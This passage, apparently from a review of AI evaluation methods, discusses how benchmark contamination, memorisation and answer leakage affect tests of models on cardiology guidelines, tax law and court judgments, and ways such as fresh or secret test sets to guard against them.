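*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) uses older material as a control. Of its 160 expert-reviewed questions, 80 come from a 2025 guideline on heart valves, and ten come from a 2021 guideline on prevention that models have probably seen in training. If a model without access to the guidelines did much better on the older questions, recall from training would be a likely reason. But with only ten older questions, one answer changes the score by ten percentage points. The older guideline also covers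 more general advice, which may be easier.

A new test set avoids memorisation for a while. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) looks for signs that models have memorised SARA, a set of U.S. tax-law problems. It then generates new problems with a similar legal structure, partly because human annotation in law is expensive. Generated problems are cheap and new to the models, but someone has to check their answers, as the label errors in ClinicalBench show.

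A model can also find the answer in the question. Judges write their account of the facts after they have decided the case, so a question that includes this account can hint at the outcome. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) warns that tests built from court registries are open to this leakage as well as to contamination, and LegalHalBench's criminal questions may leak answers too.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found such hints in judgments of the UK's Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. The initial models predicted outcomes better than people given the same texts, but the researchers warn against taking this as evidence of superior legal reasoning. When they removed the hints from the training texts, the models did almost as well as before. Judgments can therefore still be useful test material once someone has found and removed the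 hints.

Keeping the questions secret, as Yandex does with ExpertFactsQA, is probably the most reliable protection against contamination, but it prevents outsiders from checking the answer key.
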